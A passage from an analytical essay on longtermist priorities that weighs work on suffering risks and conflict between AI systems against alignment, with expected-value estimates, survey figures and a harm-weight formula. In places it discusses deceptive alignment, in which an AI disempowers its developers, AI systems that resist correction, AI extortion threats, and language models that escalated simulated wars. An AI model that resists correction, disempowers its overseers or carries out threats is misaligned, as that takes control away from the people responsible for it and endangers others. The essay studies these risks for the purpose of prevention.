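Another reader suggested that s-risks might be unusually easy to reduce. Most people mildly dislike suffering and few would fight to keep it, so a very small group that cared strongly might be able to persuade everyone else. This is a good reason to hope that a human society would limit suffering in its simulations or games. It is a weaker reason for hope if an AI has taken control, or if two AI systems are threatening each other.

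A third reader asked whether focusing on s-risks leads to different technical goals. The agenda's author replied that it changes which AI safety topics come first and makes near misses more of a concern, but that the agenda favoured topics that other researchers would also find valuable. Another contributor, Flo, wrote the newsletter's summary of the agenda. Flo also worried less about extortion than about AI systems that meet unfamiliar situations and resist correction, but was excited about the work on cooperation because it seemed useful in many scenarios and on most value systems.

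Shah saw little reason to expect an immoral AI, as opposed to an amoral one, but this has held up less well than his other remarks. The experiments on emergent misalignment have since produced malicious language models, and the Center on Long-Term Risk now has a research agenda called *Preventing Malevolent AI*. Malice is therefore more plausible than it seemed in 2020, though nobody has shown that it would be nearly as common as indifference in a system able to take control.

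### Whether enough agents would want suffering

People who think the worst outcomes are very unlikely usually argue that hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake, while a great many people want others to be happy. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that sadism, hatred and vengefulness exist, but they think the large majority of people's wishes for others are kind. Even some suffering-focused writers accept part of this argument, namely that a future civilisation would try to bring about a very good outcome, whereas a very bad one requires things to go wrong in particular ways.

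Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimated that a future civilisation would relieve more suffering elsewhere in the universe than it would create. They assumed that it would spend 40 times as many resources on aims that people today would endorse on reflection as on the opposite aims. A critic considers 10 to 1 the highest defensible ratio, though neither ratio comes from data. The critic argues that the agents that multiply and spread will tend to be those that value existence and growth, and that they may count filling planets with life as a kindness even if many of the resulting lives are miserable. If the ratio is 10 instead of 40 and everything else in the estimate stays the same, the civilisation creates more suffering than it relieves.

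Good futures may also be harder to bring about than bad ones. 80,000 Hours' September 2022 profile *'S-risks'* mentions this possibility and credits Anthony DiGiovanni with discussing it. A flourishing future may need justice, beauty and other things besides happiness, while extreme suffering is terrible on its own. If a good future needed five things, and each independently had an 80 per cent chance, the chance of getting all five would be only about a third. Many of the remaining futures could contain a lot of suffering and little to make up for it. For people who think value is complex in this way, keeping humans in control is worth less than it first appears.

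History offers evidence for both sides. Average human lives have improved in many ways, but people have also practised slavery, committed genocide and built factory farms. Someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to prevent any large new source of suffering would have been badly wrong, because factory farming followed. Digital minds might fare even worse than farmed animals, because people may find it harder to sympathise with them.

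However, most of this history is evidence for s-risks other than those from AI conflict. Factory farming harms animals as a side effect, and a future civilisation could treat digital minds the same way without any conflict. Genocide is closer to deliberate harm, but its perpetrators usually acted out of hatred for their victims, not to gain leverage over a rival. Someone whose main evidence is factory farming has more reason to work on the treatment of digital minds than on threats between AI systems.

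The argument that few agents want suffering also has a gap, because agents can threaten to cause suffering they don't want, as Alice did when she threatened Bob's animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz do list strategic reasons, alongside altruism and sadism, as a possible motive for creating minds in extreme states. But their optimism comes mainly from comparing what agents want for its own sake, which can't show how often agents would carry out threats. They also expect advanced civilisations to be good at compromise, which would help if AI systems were too.

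### Published estimates of s-risk

People who have estimated how likely s-risks are have mostly offered comparisons instead of percentages, and none of the three judgements described here comes with a calculation. In 2017, Sotala and Gloor judged s-risks about as likely as extinction. The Center on Long-Term Risk now considers the worst s-risks much less likely than extinction, and accepts that this limits the value of reducing them on some moral views. In its 2022 profile, 80,000 Hours guessed that outcomes worse than extinction were very unlikely, with a probability "much lower than risks of human extinction", and gave this as part of the reason it concentrates on extinction.

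*Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*, a forum post written after the release of GPT-4, gives one of the few outright percentages. Its author thinks there is perhaps a 90 per cent chance that several powerful AI systems will emerge at around the same time, and guesses that s-risks are 1 to 10 per cent as likely as that. Multiplying the two gives 0.9 to 9 per cent, but the author settles on a wider range of 0.1 to 10 per cent for the period until shortly after the first superintelligence.

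The supporting argument is that a single coordination failure could start a war, and that one system with perhaps a hundredth of the others' power could be enough to cause it. This is a reason to expect conflict, but most wars would not be s-risks. The post gives no model or data for the proportion that would be, and the final figure depends almost entirely on that proportion.

The range is wide enough to support either ranking. The example at the start of this section used 0.1 per cent, the bottom of the range, and alignment came out ahead by 50 to 1. At 10 per cent, with the other numbers unchanged, work on deliberate suffering would gain 0.01 × 200 = 2 units against 1 for alignment, even for someone who gives suffering no extra weight.

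Some figures in this debate are only illustrations. A critic of Brauner and Grosse-Holz supposes a one-in-a-million chance that a future civilisation will spread or simulate wildlife on the scale of a million Earths. On average, that adds as much wild-animal suffering as one Earth contains, so even a tiny chance could cancel out whatever people might do for animals on this planet. The critic calls the figure conservative but doesn't derive it.

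The comparison is even harder because "s-risk" could refer to either of two things that 80,000 Hours sees as differing greatly in likelihood. It thinks some future suffering is very likely, potentially vastly more than Earth has ever seen, but it considers a future worse than extinction very unlikely.

People who work on s-risks may also overestimate how likely these outcomes are. Many of them took up the subject because the outcomes would be so bad, not because they had evidence that they were likely. Anyone who searches the worst imaginable scenarios for the most plausible ones will tend to pick some that are less plausible than they look. But people who expect the future to go well may be biased too. Few of them have studied these risks in detail, and 80,000 Hours itself says the probability is hard to know because s-risk research is neglected.

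Better probability estimates might change fewer minds than expected. In the same example, a person who weights suffering and happiness equally would switch from alignment to preventing deliberate suffering only if the probability of such suffering were above 5 per cent. Someone who considers a future with that suffering 1,000 times as bad as the good future is good would switch at about 0.01 per cent. If a researcher showed that the probability was 1 per cent, neither person would change priorities, though people with intermediate views might.

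### The ranking in practice

80,000 Hours ranks world problems by their scale, how few people work on them and how solvable they are. AI has topped the list since 2016, according to its *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025). The June 2025 revision added AI-enabled power grabs near the top and placed s-risks among "emerging priorities", which are more speculative for now but could become critical as AI develops. In November 2026, 80,000 Hours still listed loss of control first among its core problems and s-risks among its emerging ones. It listed war between great powers as a separate core problem, but mentioned conflict between AI systems mainly as one topic that s-risk researchers study.

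S-risks are more neglected than alignment, which counts in their favour in 80,000 Hours' ranking. *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number of people working on AI alignment and control at around 1,000. 80,000 Hours' 2022 profile of s-risks counted fewer than 50 people working explicitly on them, so alignment had at least twenty times as many, if counts made several years apart are comparable. 80,000 Hours still ranks s-risks lower because it considers outcomes worse than extinction much less likely and knows of fewer good opportunities to work on them. It labels the s-risk profile "exploratory", meaning that it did not investigate the problem at length.

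*Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* disagrees about how solvable the problems are. It compares preventing s-risks to not shooting the people next to you at a shooting range, which is much easier than hitting the centre of the target. It adds that AI systems might resist alignment but would have reasons to adopt tools that help them avoid war. The comparison is less reassuring when the risk comes from conflict between AI systems, because the bystanders are then in danger from two other people shooting at each other.

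Google DeepMind's approach to safety covers alignment but leaves out many of the risks that arise between systems. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, divide the dangers into four groups:

- **Misuse:** a user tells an AI to cause harm that its developer doesn't want.
- **Misalignment:** an AI knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent.
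- **Mistakes:** an AI causes harm without realising it.
- **Structural risks:** several people, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

The plan covers misuse and misalignment. Its main concern is deceptive alignment, in which an AI pursues a long-term goal that people don't want and deliberately disempowers them to achieve it.

A war between two AI systems could fall under several of these headings. If it went against the developer's wishes, it would be misalignment if the system started it and misuse if a user ordered it. But if each system did what its developer intended and the two still failed to reach a settlement, the harm would probably be structural, and the plan doesn't address it. Shah and colleagues also postpone work on new dangers from superintelligence, which would include many of the scenarios that worry people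 focused on suffering.

Shah and colleagues leave out structural risks because each tends to need its own solution, and because many require new norms or institutions that a single AI developer can't create. The omission doesn't mean that Google DeepMind considers these risks less serious. Shah and colleagues add that better alignment techniques would help with these risks indirectly, since governments could then require AI systems to follow rules that are hard to specify precisely. Their decision shows what a large AI company thinks its technical staff can do, but it is weaker evidence about what longtermists in general should do.

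Funders are moving towards AI as well. EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of donors in the effective altruism community, has announced that it is closing its Long-Term Future Fund and launching a Transformative AI Fund, which will focus mainly on technical safety and governance. Those areas are broad enough to include research on AI conflict, so the change shows a preference for AI over other long-term causes more clearly than a preference for alignment over conflict research.

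### What alignment researchers could do about s-risks

Some suffering-focused longtermists think that alignment researchers are better placed to reduce s-risks than current s-risk specialists. Many of these specialists chose the field for moral reasons and started without machine learning expertise, yet some of the most promising measures depend on how developers build and train powerful AI systems. Yudkowsky, for example, proposed keeping an AI's goals far from any that would produce something worse than extinction. Judging whether such a safeguard would work requires an understanding of the system.

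Focusing on the systems themselves also makes forecasting somewhat easier. Nobody can predict in detail what a war between superintelligent systems would look like, but an AI with stable goals will keep pursuing them in many different circumstances. People who influence its goals or how it makes decisions may therefore affect its behaviour long afterwards. For instance, they could try to avoid building systems that have spiteful tendencies or that bargain recklessly because they have little to lose.

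This would be a separate task from alignment, though it calls for many of the same skills. Researchers who expect alignment to fail could try to make the failure less dangerous, and those who expect it to succeed could look for the errors most likely to produce a near miss. Ordinary alignment work might raise some s-risks and lower others, but a set of projects that included targeted safeguards could advance alignment and reduce s-risks overall. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also favour a mixture, in which longtermists fund some research on worst-case AI safety alongside efforts to prevent extinction, and each person does what they are best at.

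The proposal is aimed at alignment researchers who already think about broader strategy, and many of them don't need to change jobs. It may be too early to design good safeguards, because nobody knows exactly what transformative AI will look like. If so, these researchers could continue their alignment work and watch for when work on s-risks becomes practical. They would probably notice this before anyone else.

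## The case from wars that destroy value, without a focus on suffering

Someone who gives suffering no special weight can still want to prevent wars between AI systems, because such wars could ruin a future that would otherwise go well. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists three reasons that apply even to people who don't care about suffering. A conflict could end humanity's prospects directly, make some other catastrophe more likely, or waste so many resources that civilisation achieves far less than it might have.

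Three well-known research agendas are based on concerns of this kind. All three recommend more work on interactions among many AI systems, but none recommends putting that work ahead of alignment.

### What the researchers think is at stake

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed cooperative AI as a field of research. Its examples of cooperation problems range from a car crossing several lanes of traffic to avoiding nuclear war, and it puts the stakes of the largest at trillions of dollars or millions of lives. It discusses pandemics at some length. Countries would all gain from sharing outbreak data and pooling medical supplies, but a government that promises to share its supplies will be under great pressure to break the promise once people start dying.

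Dafoe and colleagues describe alignment as a "vertical" problem, in which a machine should do what one person wants. Cooperative AI mostly concerns "horizontal" problems, in which several parties' wishes all count. Although Dafoe and colleagues think alignment researchers give too little attention to bargaining, trust and commitment, they take the agents' goals as given and leave alignment to others. They ask only that AI researchers aim for cooperation as well as safety, fairness, interpretability and robustness.

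They also tried to measure the neglect. In constant-sum games, such as chess and Go, the players have nothing to gain by cooperating. Such situations are rare. When two players each have two options, there are 144 distinct ways to rank the outcomes, and the great majority contain some common interest. Yet when machine learning papers cited multi-agent research, 10 to 15 per cent of the citations were to work on purely competitive games, compared with 2 per cent for economics papers. The count relied on keywords, so it gives only a rough idea of how things stood in 2020.

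Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, consider a much worse outcome, human extinction. They limit themselves to extinction because it is more concrete than other catastrophes and people agree more readily that it would be bad. They note that most technical safety research concerns one person giving instructions to one AI system, but they don't expect that situation to last. They expect that once somebody has a powerful system that follows instructions, other people will want a share of the control, the makers will want to sell copies, and rivals will build their own. Many people would then soon be using many systems, whose combined effects nobody has planned.

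Critch and Krueger give evidence for both optimism and pessimism about what happens next. People sometimes coordinate well on new technology. Scientists discovered in 1973 that certain chemicals damage the ozone layer, and by 1987 governments had agreed to ban them. But in the First World War, generals had machine guns and poison gas without tactics suited to them, and enormous numbers of soldiers died. Critch and Krueger also ask the reader to imagine that, ten years from now, half of humanity can think a thousand times faster than people do now. Science and diplomacy might flourish, or pollution and power grabs might happen too fast for anyone to respond.

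They don't say which is more likely. They conclude that it would be wise to study the technical problems of many people using many systems before the world needs the answers. In the preface, they say that they are not ranking the 29 research directions they describe, or arguing that avoiding extinction should override other ethical aims.

Critch went a little further in two later posts. The first, from November 2020, stressed the value of research on systems that serve many people, but described no concrete route to extinction. The second, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, from March 2021, tells several stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine is the cause. In one type of story, automated companies trade with each other until together they need nothing from anyone else. If one company held back, a competitor would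 take its place, so the process would continue. Critics have asked at what point a company aligned with its shareholders would start using its resources against them.

Critch considers wars a more obvious example of such a process, and he wants people who worry about extinction to pay more attention to all such processes. This is the closest any of these writers comes to claiming priority, and it only concerns where additional effort should go. It also gives less support to work on war than it might seem to, because the automated companies never fight anyone. Preventing that disaster might call for economic regulation instead of better bargaining between rivals.

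Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) deliberately chose smaller-scale examples in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They count any case as conflict if agents with different goals end up with an outcome that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. This includes wars, lawsuits, overfishing, and an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. In one test they cite, language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. In nearly half of the runs, even the best models overused the resource until it collapsed.

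Hammond and colleagues consider risks from many interacting systems "systematically underappreciated and understudied" and want researchers to start evaluating them urgently. They say researchers have understandably neglected these risks because they haven't yet made even a single advanced system safe. Their work doesn't cover alignment, but they say they don't mean to diminish its importance. The camps also overlap, since Clifton, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's conflict agenda, is a lead organiser of the 2025 work.

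People who think reducing conflict should come first therefore need to do more than cite these agendas. They also need an argument about how much value wars would destroy and how much of that loss anyone could prevent.

### How a war could destroy the future's value

**Extinction as a by-product.** Two AI systems at war could kill everyone even if neither intended to. As Critch and Krueger point out, people can live only within narrow ranges of temperature, air pressure and radiation, and they need oxygen, clean water and a complex diet. Machines already work under the sea and on Mars. A large change to the planet is therefore likely to kill people long before it stops machines. If one system darkened the sky to cut off its rival's solar power, for example, people would starve.

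Critch and Krueger make the point about any AI that transforms the Earth in ways people can't stop, whether or not there is a war. They also describe how a smaller conflict could lead to the same result. Suppose people deploy a powerful system whose side effects they can cope with, and later fight a war among themselves that destroys the resources they needed to cope. They can then no longer survive those side effects, even though the system hasn't changed.

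As with other routes to extinction, the size of the loss depends on who replaces humanity. Critch and Krueger leave open whether humanity would count as extinct if only digital copies of human minds remained.

AI systems could also escalate a dispute into a "flash war" faster than people can intervene. One system sees unusual activity and moves its weapons to protect them. Its rival takes this as preparation for an attack and moves its own. If each expects to lose by waiting, one may attack, and the war may be over before national leaders know it has begun.

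The name comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms helped drive American share prices down within minutes. The comparison is imperfect because most prices recovered the same day, while a missile strike can't be reversed.

In some experiments, language models have escalated conflicts. Hammond and colleagues describe a study by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which AI agents controlled eight imaginary countries. All five language models tested escalated at least some of the time, and arms races developed even when the starting position was neutral and peaceful options were available. In other studies, language models often responded more aggressively than people did in the same military simulations. But these studies used 2024 models in simulations where nobody could get hurt, so they are weak evidence of how a much more capable system would behave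 with real weapons. Hammond and colleagues think a sufficiently reliable AI adviser could even make escalation less likely, since it could take in more information than a general and better estimate its own uncertainty.

An ordinary war might make little difference on a cosmic scale. Nearly all the matter and energy that a spacefaring civilisation could use lies beyond the Earth, so a war that wrecked every factory on the planet but left people able to rebuild would mainly cause a delay. If rebuilding took 1,000 years and civilisation then lasted a billion, the delay would take up about a millionth of the future.

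A permanent arms race could waste far more value. If two powers each spent 10 per cent of their resources on weapons for as long as they existed, they would lose 10 per cent of the future's value even if they never fought.

**A lasting bad settlement.** The peace that follows a war might waste more value than the fighting destroyed. Suppose two powers agree to leave a fifth of the stars within reach empty as a buffer zone, and neither ever trusts the other enough to change the agreement. They lose a fifth of the future's potential value, four times as much as they would lose in a war that permanently destroyed 5 per cent of it. If one side instead wins outright and cares only about something worthless, nearly all of that value is lost.

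Dafoe and colleagues describe a milder version of this danger when they argue for starting early. Cooperation depends on shared vocabularies, norms and precedents, and poor ones can become hard to replace once everyone has adapted to them. In a small demonstration, Hammond and colleagues trained one model on the American rule that drivers pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on a rule, which they describe as Indian, of pulling over to the left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Either rule works well if everyone follows it. Drivers can learn a new rule, but rival powers that have built their armed forces around incompatible expectations may find it much harder to change.

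Critch and Krueger leave out futures in which people survive but achieve far less than they could have, partly to avoid arguing about which futures would count. Their focus on extinction therefore understates the loss a war could cause, as judged by someone who cares about the value of the whole future.

### Whether settling space would make war more destructive

Spreading a civilisation over many stars makes it less likely that a war will destroy all of it, but may not reduce the expected loss. If a war has a 10 per cent chance of destroying a civilisation that lives on one planet, the expected loss is 10 per cent of its value. If the civilisation instead has ten equally valuable star systems, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of destruction, the chance of losing all ten is only one in ten billion, but the expected loss is still 10 per cent.

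Spreading out reduces the expected loss only if it makes each place safer, or if survivors can resettle destroyed places. Someone who especially cares that humanity survives at all has a stronger reason to welcome spreading out.

Physics gives attackers some advantages. A one-kilogram object travelling at half the speed of light carries about as much energy as three million tonnes of TNT, some 200 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. A planet can't move out of the way, and warnings would be short compared with the distances. If an attacker four light years away launched a weapon at 90 per cent of the speed of light, the light from the launch would arrive only about five months before the weapon did.

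Other facts favour defenders. An attacker has to provide that energy in advance and send an invasion force years from its supplies, while the defender can draw on the output of a star. At such speeds even a cloud of dust could wreck an incoming weapon, although the fragments might still do damage. Small habitats could move at random to make themselves harder to hit, since a change in speed of one metre per second would put a habitat about 2,600 kilometres from its expected position a month later. An attacker that wants a star system for its resources also gains little by destroying it.

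If defence is easier than attack, later wars should be rarer and less destructive. But whoever reaches a star system first could then keep it almost indefinitely, which would give rivals a strong reason to fight over the first launches. Everyone would still live in one place at that point, so a war could destroy everything. Easier defence would also make it hard to intervene if a distant ruler turned out to be cruel.

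Attackers might also avoid the distance problem by sending malicious code, which travels at the speed of light. If every settlement ran copies of the same AI system, one successful attack could work on all of them, and the separate 10 per cent risks would no longer be independent. Negotiation would be harder too, because a reply from a neighbour four light years away would take at least eight years to arrive. These arguments concern which weapons are physically possible more than how often anyone would use them, so they don't settle whether space would make war more or less destructive overall.

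### How the loss compares with misalignment

Suppose a future in which everything goes well is worth 100 points, and two kinds of war could reduce that value. The expected loss from each is its probability multiplied by the value it would destroy. A 2 per cent chance of a war that destroys everything gives an expected loss of 0.02 × 100 = 2 points. A 10 per cent chance of a war that destroys 5 per cent of the value gives an expected loss of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points. The smaller war is five times as likely, but its expected loss is a quarter as large, so people who mainly fear losing a good future should focus on wars that could end it.

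The 10 per cent chance of losing control to an indifferent AI, from the earlier example, accounts for a loss of 10 points, four times the loss from both wars together. If alignment work and work on conflict each removed a tenth of the loss they address, alignment work would gain 1 point and work on conflict would gain 0.25.

Neglect could reverse this. Suppose that, for every problem, doubling the number of people working on it removes the same share of the loss. The good done by one more person is then proportional to the loss divided by the number of people already working on the problem. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on alignment and control. One more person would then do as much good in AI conflict as in alignment and control if 250 people already worked on AI conflict, and more good if fewer did.

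The weak point is the assumption that the same effort would achieve as much in either field. Shah thought that technical work could do more about misalignment than about conflict. Diplomats and arms-control experts may also already be doing some of what conflict researchers hope to do.

The figures for war also apply only if there is a good future left to destroy. With a 10 per cent chance of misalignment, the expected loss from war falls to 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25 points. Someone who thinks misalignment has a 50 per cent chance expects to lose 50 points to it and only 1.25 to war. Pessimism about alignment therefore makes conflict look less important on this view, since a war between two AI systems that both care only about paperclips destroys nothing of value.

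A suffering-focused person can't dismiss that war so easily, because its victims might be able to suffer. This is one of the clearest practical differences between the two cases for working on conflict. The case based on lost value is mostly about wars between systems that would otherwise have built something good, while the suffering-focused case also covers wars between systems that wouldn't.

The comparison understates the importance of reducing conflict if rivalry itself causes misalignment. Critch and Krueger describe developers who cut safety work to beat a competitor, and armed forces that deploy a dangerous system out of desperation. If fear of a rival raised the chance of misalignment from 5 to 10 per cent, removing that fear would save 5 points, twice the loss from both wars. But easing a race between developers and teaching AI systems to bargain are different tasks, and success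 at one may do little for the other.

People who focus on suffering may also rank the wars differently. One war might destroy everything painlessly, while a smaller one destroys 5 per cent of the future's resources and leaves the victor using another 0.1 per cent to torture its enemies. If the harm weight, *w*, is 1, the smaller war does 5.1 points of damage and total destruction does 100. If *w* is 1,000, the torture alone does 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 points of damage, so the smaller war does 105 and is worse. The ranking changes when *w* reaches about 950.

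For people who hold the Asymmetry, total destruction would be terrible for the people it killed, but the empty universe afterwards would not be a further loss, so it would take much less torture to make the other war worse. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about both wars and still disagree about which one to prevent.

### Expert estimates of war as a route to catastrophe

The 2 per cent in the example is invented, and nobody seems to have published a good estimate. The closest is in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021). In August 2020 they sent questions to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated the probability that it had happened in each of several ways.

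War was one of five named scenarios, and the median estimate for each was between 10 and 12.5 per cent. Someone who shared the median view of war and thought the total risk from AI was 10 per cent would therefore put the risk from war at 1 to 1.25 per cent, a little over half the figure in the example.

But the survey defined war as a conflict between humans in which people deliberately used the weapons, and which wouldn't have led to catastrophe without advances in AI. A war that AI systems started and fought by themselves doesn't fit that definition. It might come under "other scenarios", which had the highest median, 20 per cent, or under a scenario in which several AI systems seek influence and then fail catastrophically. One reader pointed out that the definition seemed to include a nuclear war that an aligned AI, built in time, would have prevented. Clarke and colleagues had meant to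 include such cases, but acknowledged that respondents might not have realised this.

The respondents also disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70 per cent or more, while 64 per cent of respondents put at least three of the scenarios at 10 per cent or below. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (choosing answers at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about the odds of a fair die). Clarke and colleagues took this as a reason to study the neglected scenarios in more detail.

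More recent surveys cover either AI catastrophes in general or weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the views of a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The sources forecasters mentioned most often for such events were errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

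The panel also estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. If AI progresses slowly up to 2030, the median expert puts this chance at 2 per cent by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the estimate rises to 10 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute gives no separate figure for war. The survivors of such a catastrophe might rebuild, so most of the 10 per cent may belong with the partial losses in the example rather than the total ones.

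MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* covers risks closer to war but uses a much lower threshold for catastrophe. Its 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk over the five years to 2030. One category covers cyberattacks, the development of weapons, and other uses of AI to cause mass harm. The experts gave it a 21 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome if companies and governments took no new measures, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). With cost-effective countermeasures, the estimate stayed above 10 per cent. The experts also ranked competition as one of the five risks with the most severe expected harm.

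However, $100 billion in damage is enough to count as catastrophic in the MIT study. Dafoe and colleagues put the economic damage from COVID-19 in the tens of trillions, at least a hundred times as much, and few people think the pandemic noticeably reduced the value of the long-term future. A serious cyberattack could meet the threshold without a war. The 21 per cent is a reason for governments to act soon, but it can't replace the 2 per cent in the example, because that was the chance of losing everything.

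## How much executed threats weigh on different moral views

How much executed threats matter depends largely on the harm weight, *w*, which is the number of units that must be spent on the best goods to offset one unit spent on the worst harms.

In a footnote to their Forethought essay about Alice and Bob, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suppose that executed threats take up 1 per cent of all resources and do as much harm as those resources allow. If harms and goods weigh equally, the future loses 2 percentage points of its value. If harms weigh 100 times as much as goods, the future is worse than nothing.

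Both results follow from a short formula. Let *t* be the share of resources that goes to executed threats, and suppose that everything else goes to the best possible goods. If a future without threats is worth 1, the value of the future is

*V* = (1 − *t*) − *wt*

Each unit spent on a threat lowers *V* in two ways, because it does harm and can no longer be spent on anything good. With *t* at 1 per cent and *w* = 1, *V* is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. With *w* = 100, it is 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01, so the future is slightly worse than nothing. Setting *V* to zero gives *t* = 1/(1 + *w*), the share of resources at which the harm cancels out all the good.

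| Harm weight (*w*) | Value of the future if *t* = 1% | Share of threats that cancels all the good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 9.1% |
| 100 | −0.01 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | −9.01 | 0.1% |

The 1 per cent figure is a round number, not a forecast. Forethought says that its essay doesn't cover threats in depth and that little has been written about them publicly, partly because learning about the subject can make threats more likely.

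The formula also assumes that people use all the other resources perfectly, which MacAskill doesn't expect. His best guess is that humanity, if it survives, will achieve 5 to 10 per cent of the value it could (MacAskill and Moorhouse 2025, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay). If the other resources do only a tenth as much good as they could, the value of the future is 0.1(1 − *t*) − *wt*. Threats that use 1 per cent of resources then cancel all the good when *w* is about 10, not 99.

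But threateners may do less harm than they could, just as altruists do less good than they could. If the threats also do only a tenth of the possible harm, the two corrections cancel and the break-even point returns to 99. It therefore depends on how efficiently threateners produce harm relative to how efficiently everyone else produces good.

### Where a high harm weight comes from

The harm weight *w* is the product of two ratios: how much more a given amount of suffering matters than the same amount of happiness, and how much more suffering than happiness a given quantity of energy can produce. One person might reach a *w* of 100 by putting the first ratio at 100 and the second at 1, while another might do the reverse. A third might put both at 10, so moderate opinions about each ratio can lead to an extreme conclusion.

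The distinction matters because moral argument might change the first person's ratio, while the second person would need to learn something about how minds work. People who give the worst suffering absolute priority have no finite *w*, so for them a single executed threat of the worst kind makes the future worse than nothing.

A limit on how good the future can get also creates an asymmetry, but one that grows as the future improves instead of acting as a fixed multiplier. Suppose that each star system full of happy people closes half of the remaining gap to the highest possible value, so the first is worth 0.5, the second 0.25, the third 0.125 and so on. Suppose also that miserable systems are counted separately, and that the first is as bad as the first happy one is good. For someone with this view, *w* starts at 1. Once there are ten happy systems, an eleventh would add only about 0.0005,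 while a first miserable one would still subtract 0.5, so *w* is 1,024 even though the person has no special concern about suffering.

### Whether suffering is cheaper to produce than happiness

Carl Shulman argued in a 2012 blog post that pleasure and pain should take about the same amount of energy to produce. According to Knutsson (2017), Shulman imagines computing hardware designed to produce as much pleasure as possible per joule, and other hardware designed to do the same for pain. By default, Shulman expects the two to produce equal amounts.

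One reason for this view is that evolution may have given people a misleading impression of how pain compares with pleasure. An animal loses far more potential offspring by dying than it gains from a single mating, so animals may have evolved pains that are stronger than their pleasures. Engineers who design new minds wouldn't have to copy that imbalance. If Shulman is right, people who set a high *w* by comparing the worst agony with the greatest joy they know of should lower it.

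Knutsson's main objection is that nobody has said what a unit of pleasure or pain is. He compares asking whether pleasure or pain is more energy-efficient to asking the same about fear and pride, which nobody could answer without knowing how much fear is equivalent to how much pride. The unit could be the smallest difference a person can notice, but a machine might register an enormous number of tiny differences in pain without suffering very badly in any sense people care about.

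He also points out that energy efficiency is different from intensity. The hardware that produces the most pleasure per joule might do so through a vast number of mild experiences. Hardware for pleasure and hardware for pain could therefore be equally efficient even if the worst possible pain were far more intense than the best possible pleasure. Equal efficiency would matter little to people who give priority only to extreme suffering.

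Shulman's comparison leaves out the cost of designing and building the hardware, and Knutsson thinks hardware for pain might be cheaper or easier to make than hardware for pleasure. Construction costs could matter more to a threatener than running costs, because the threatener needs hardware that could do the harm but hopes never to switch it on.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* questions the assumption that pleasure and suffering are symmetric. If intense pain helped animals compete in the past, it might do the same for artificial minds in a competitive future, whatever engineers could build in principle. People's experience may also lead them to underestimate how bad suffering is, rather than overestimate it. They evolved to want to keep living almost no matter what, which could make them too ready to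 believe that the good in life outweighs the bad. Most people also haven't felt the worst possible suffering, just as they haven't felt the greatest possible pleasure.

The reply also argues that the worst pain would matter more than the best pleasure even if the two were equally intense, because suffering is a problem for the being that suffers, while the absence of happiness is a problem for nobody if no one exists to miss it. This is an argument for giving suffering a high moral weight, and it doesn't depend on how much it takes to produce either experience.

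These replies show that equal efficiency is an assumption, but not that suffering takes fewer resources to produce. Knutsson's doubts about units are also a reason not to be confident in any ratio, including 100 to 1. People whose moral views lead them to a high *w* therefore have a better basis for it than people who rely on a guess about future hardware. The guess still matters to a classical utilitarian, who has few other reasons to put *w* far above 1.

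### Whether the value of the future has limits

The formula treats value as linear, so twice as many happy star systems are twice as good. *No Easy Eutopia*, a companion essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse, explains why many people find this hard to accept. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on a linear view an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what is possible. Someone with this view would also prefer a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed wonderful civilisation in our solar system.

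An upper limit on value avoids these conclusions, but only if it applies to the difference that humanity makes. If it applies instead to the value of the entire universe, which may contain vast numbers of alien civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, the curve of value is almost straight, so the formula still works.

People who accept a limit of that kind then have to choose whether to subtract the harms from the goods and apply the limit to what is left, or apply the limit to the goods alone and subtract the harms afterwards. This choice makes an enormous difference to how much threats matter.

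In the example where each happy star system closes half of the remaining gap to the maximum, suppose that humanity settles all ten thousand billion billion stars within its reach, and that one system is miserable and the rest are happy. Someone who subtracts the bad from the good first still has nearly all the happy systems left, so the future is worth almost exactly 1. Someone who counts them separately values the happy systems at 1 and the miserable one at −0.5, so a single bad system halves the value of the future. Proportionally, that one system is like the world today spending about four millionths of a cent of its total wealth on something bad.

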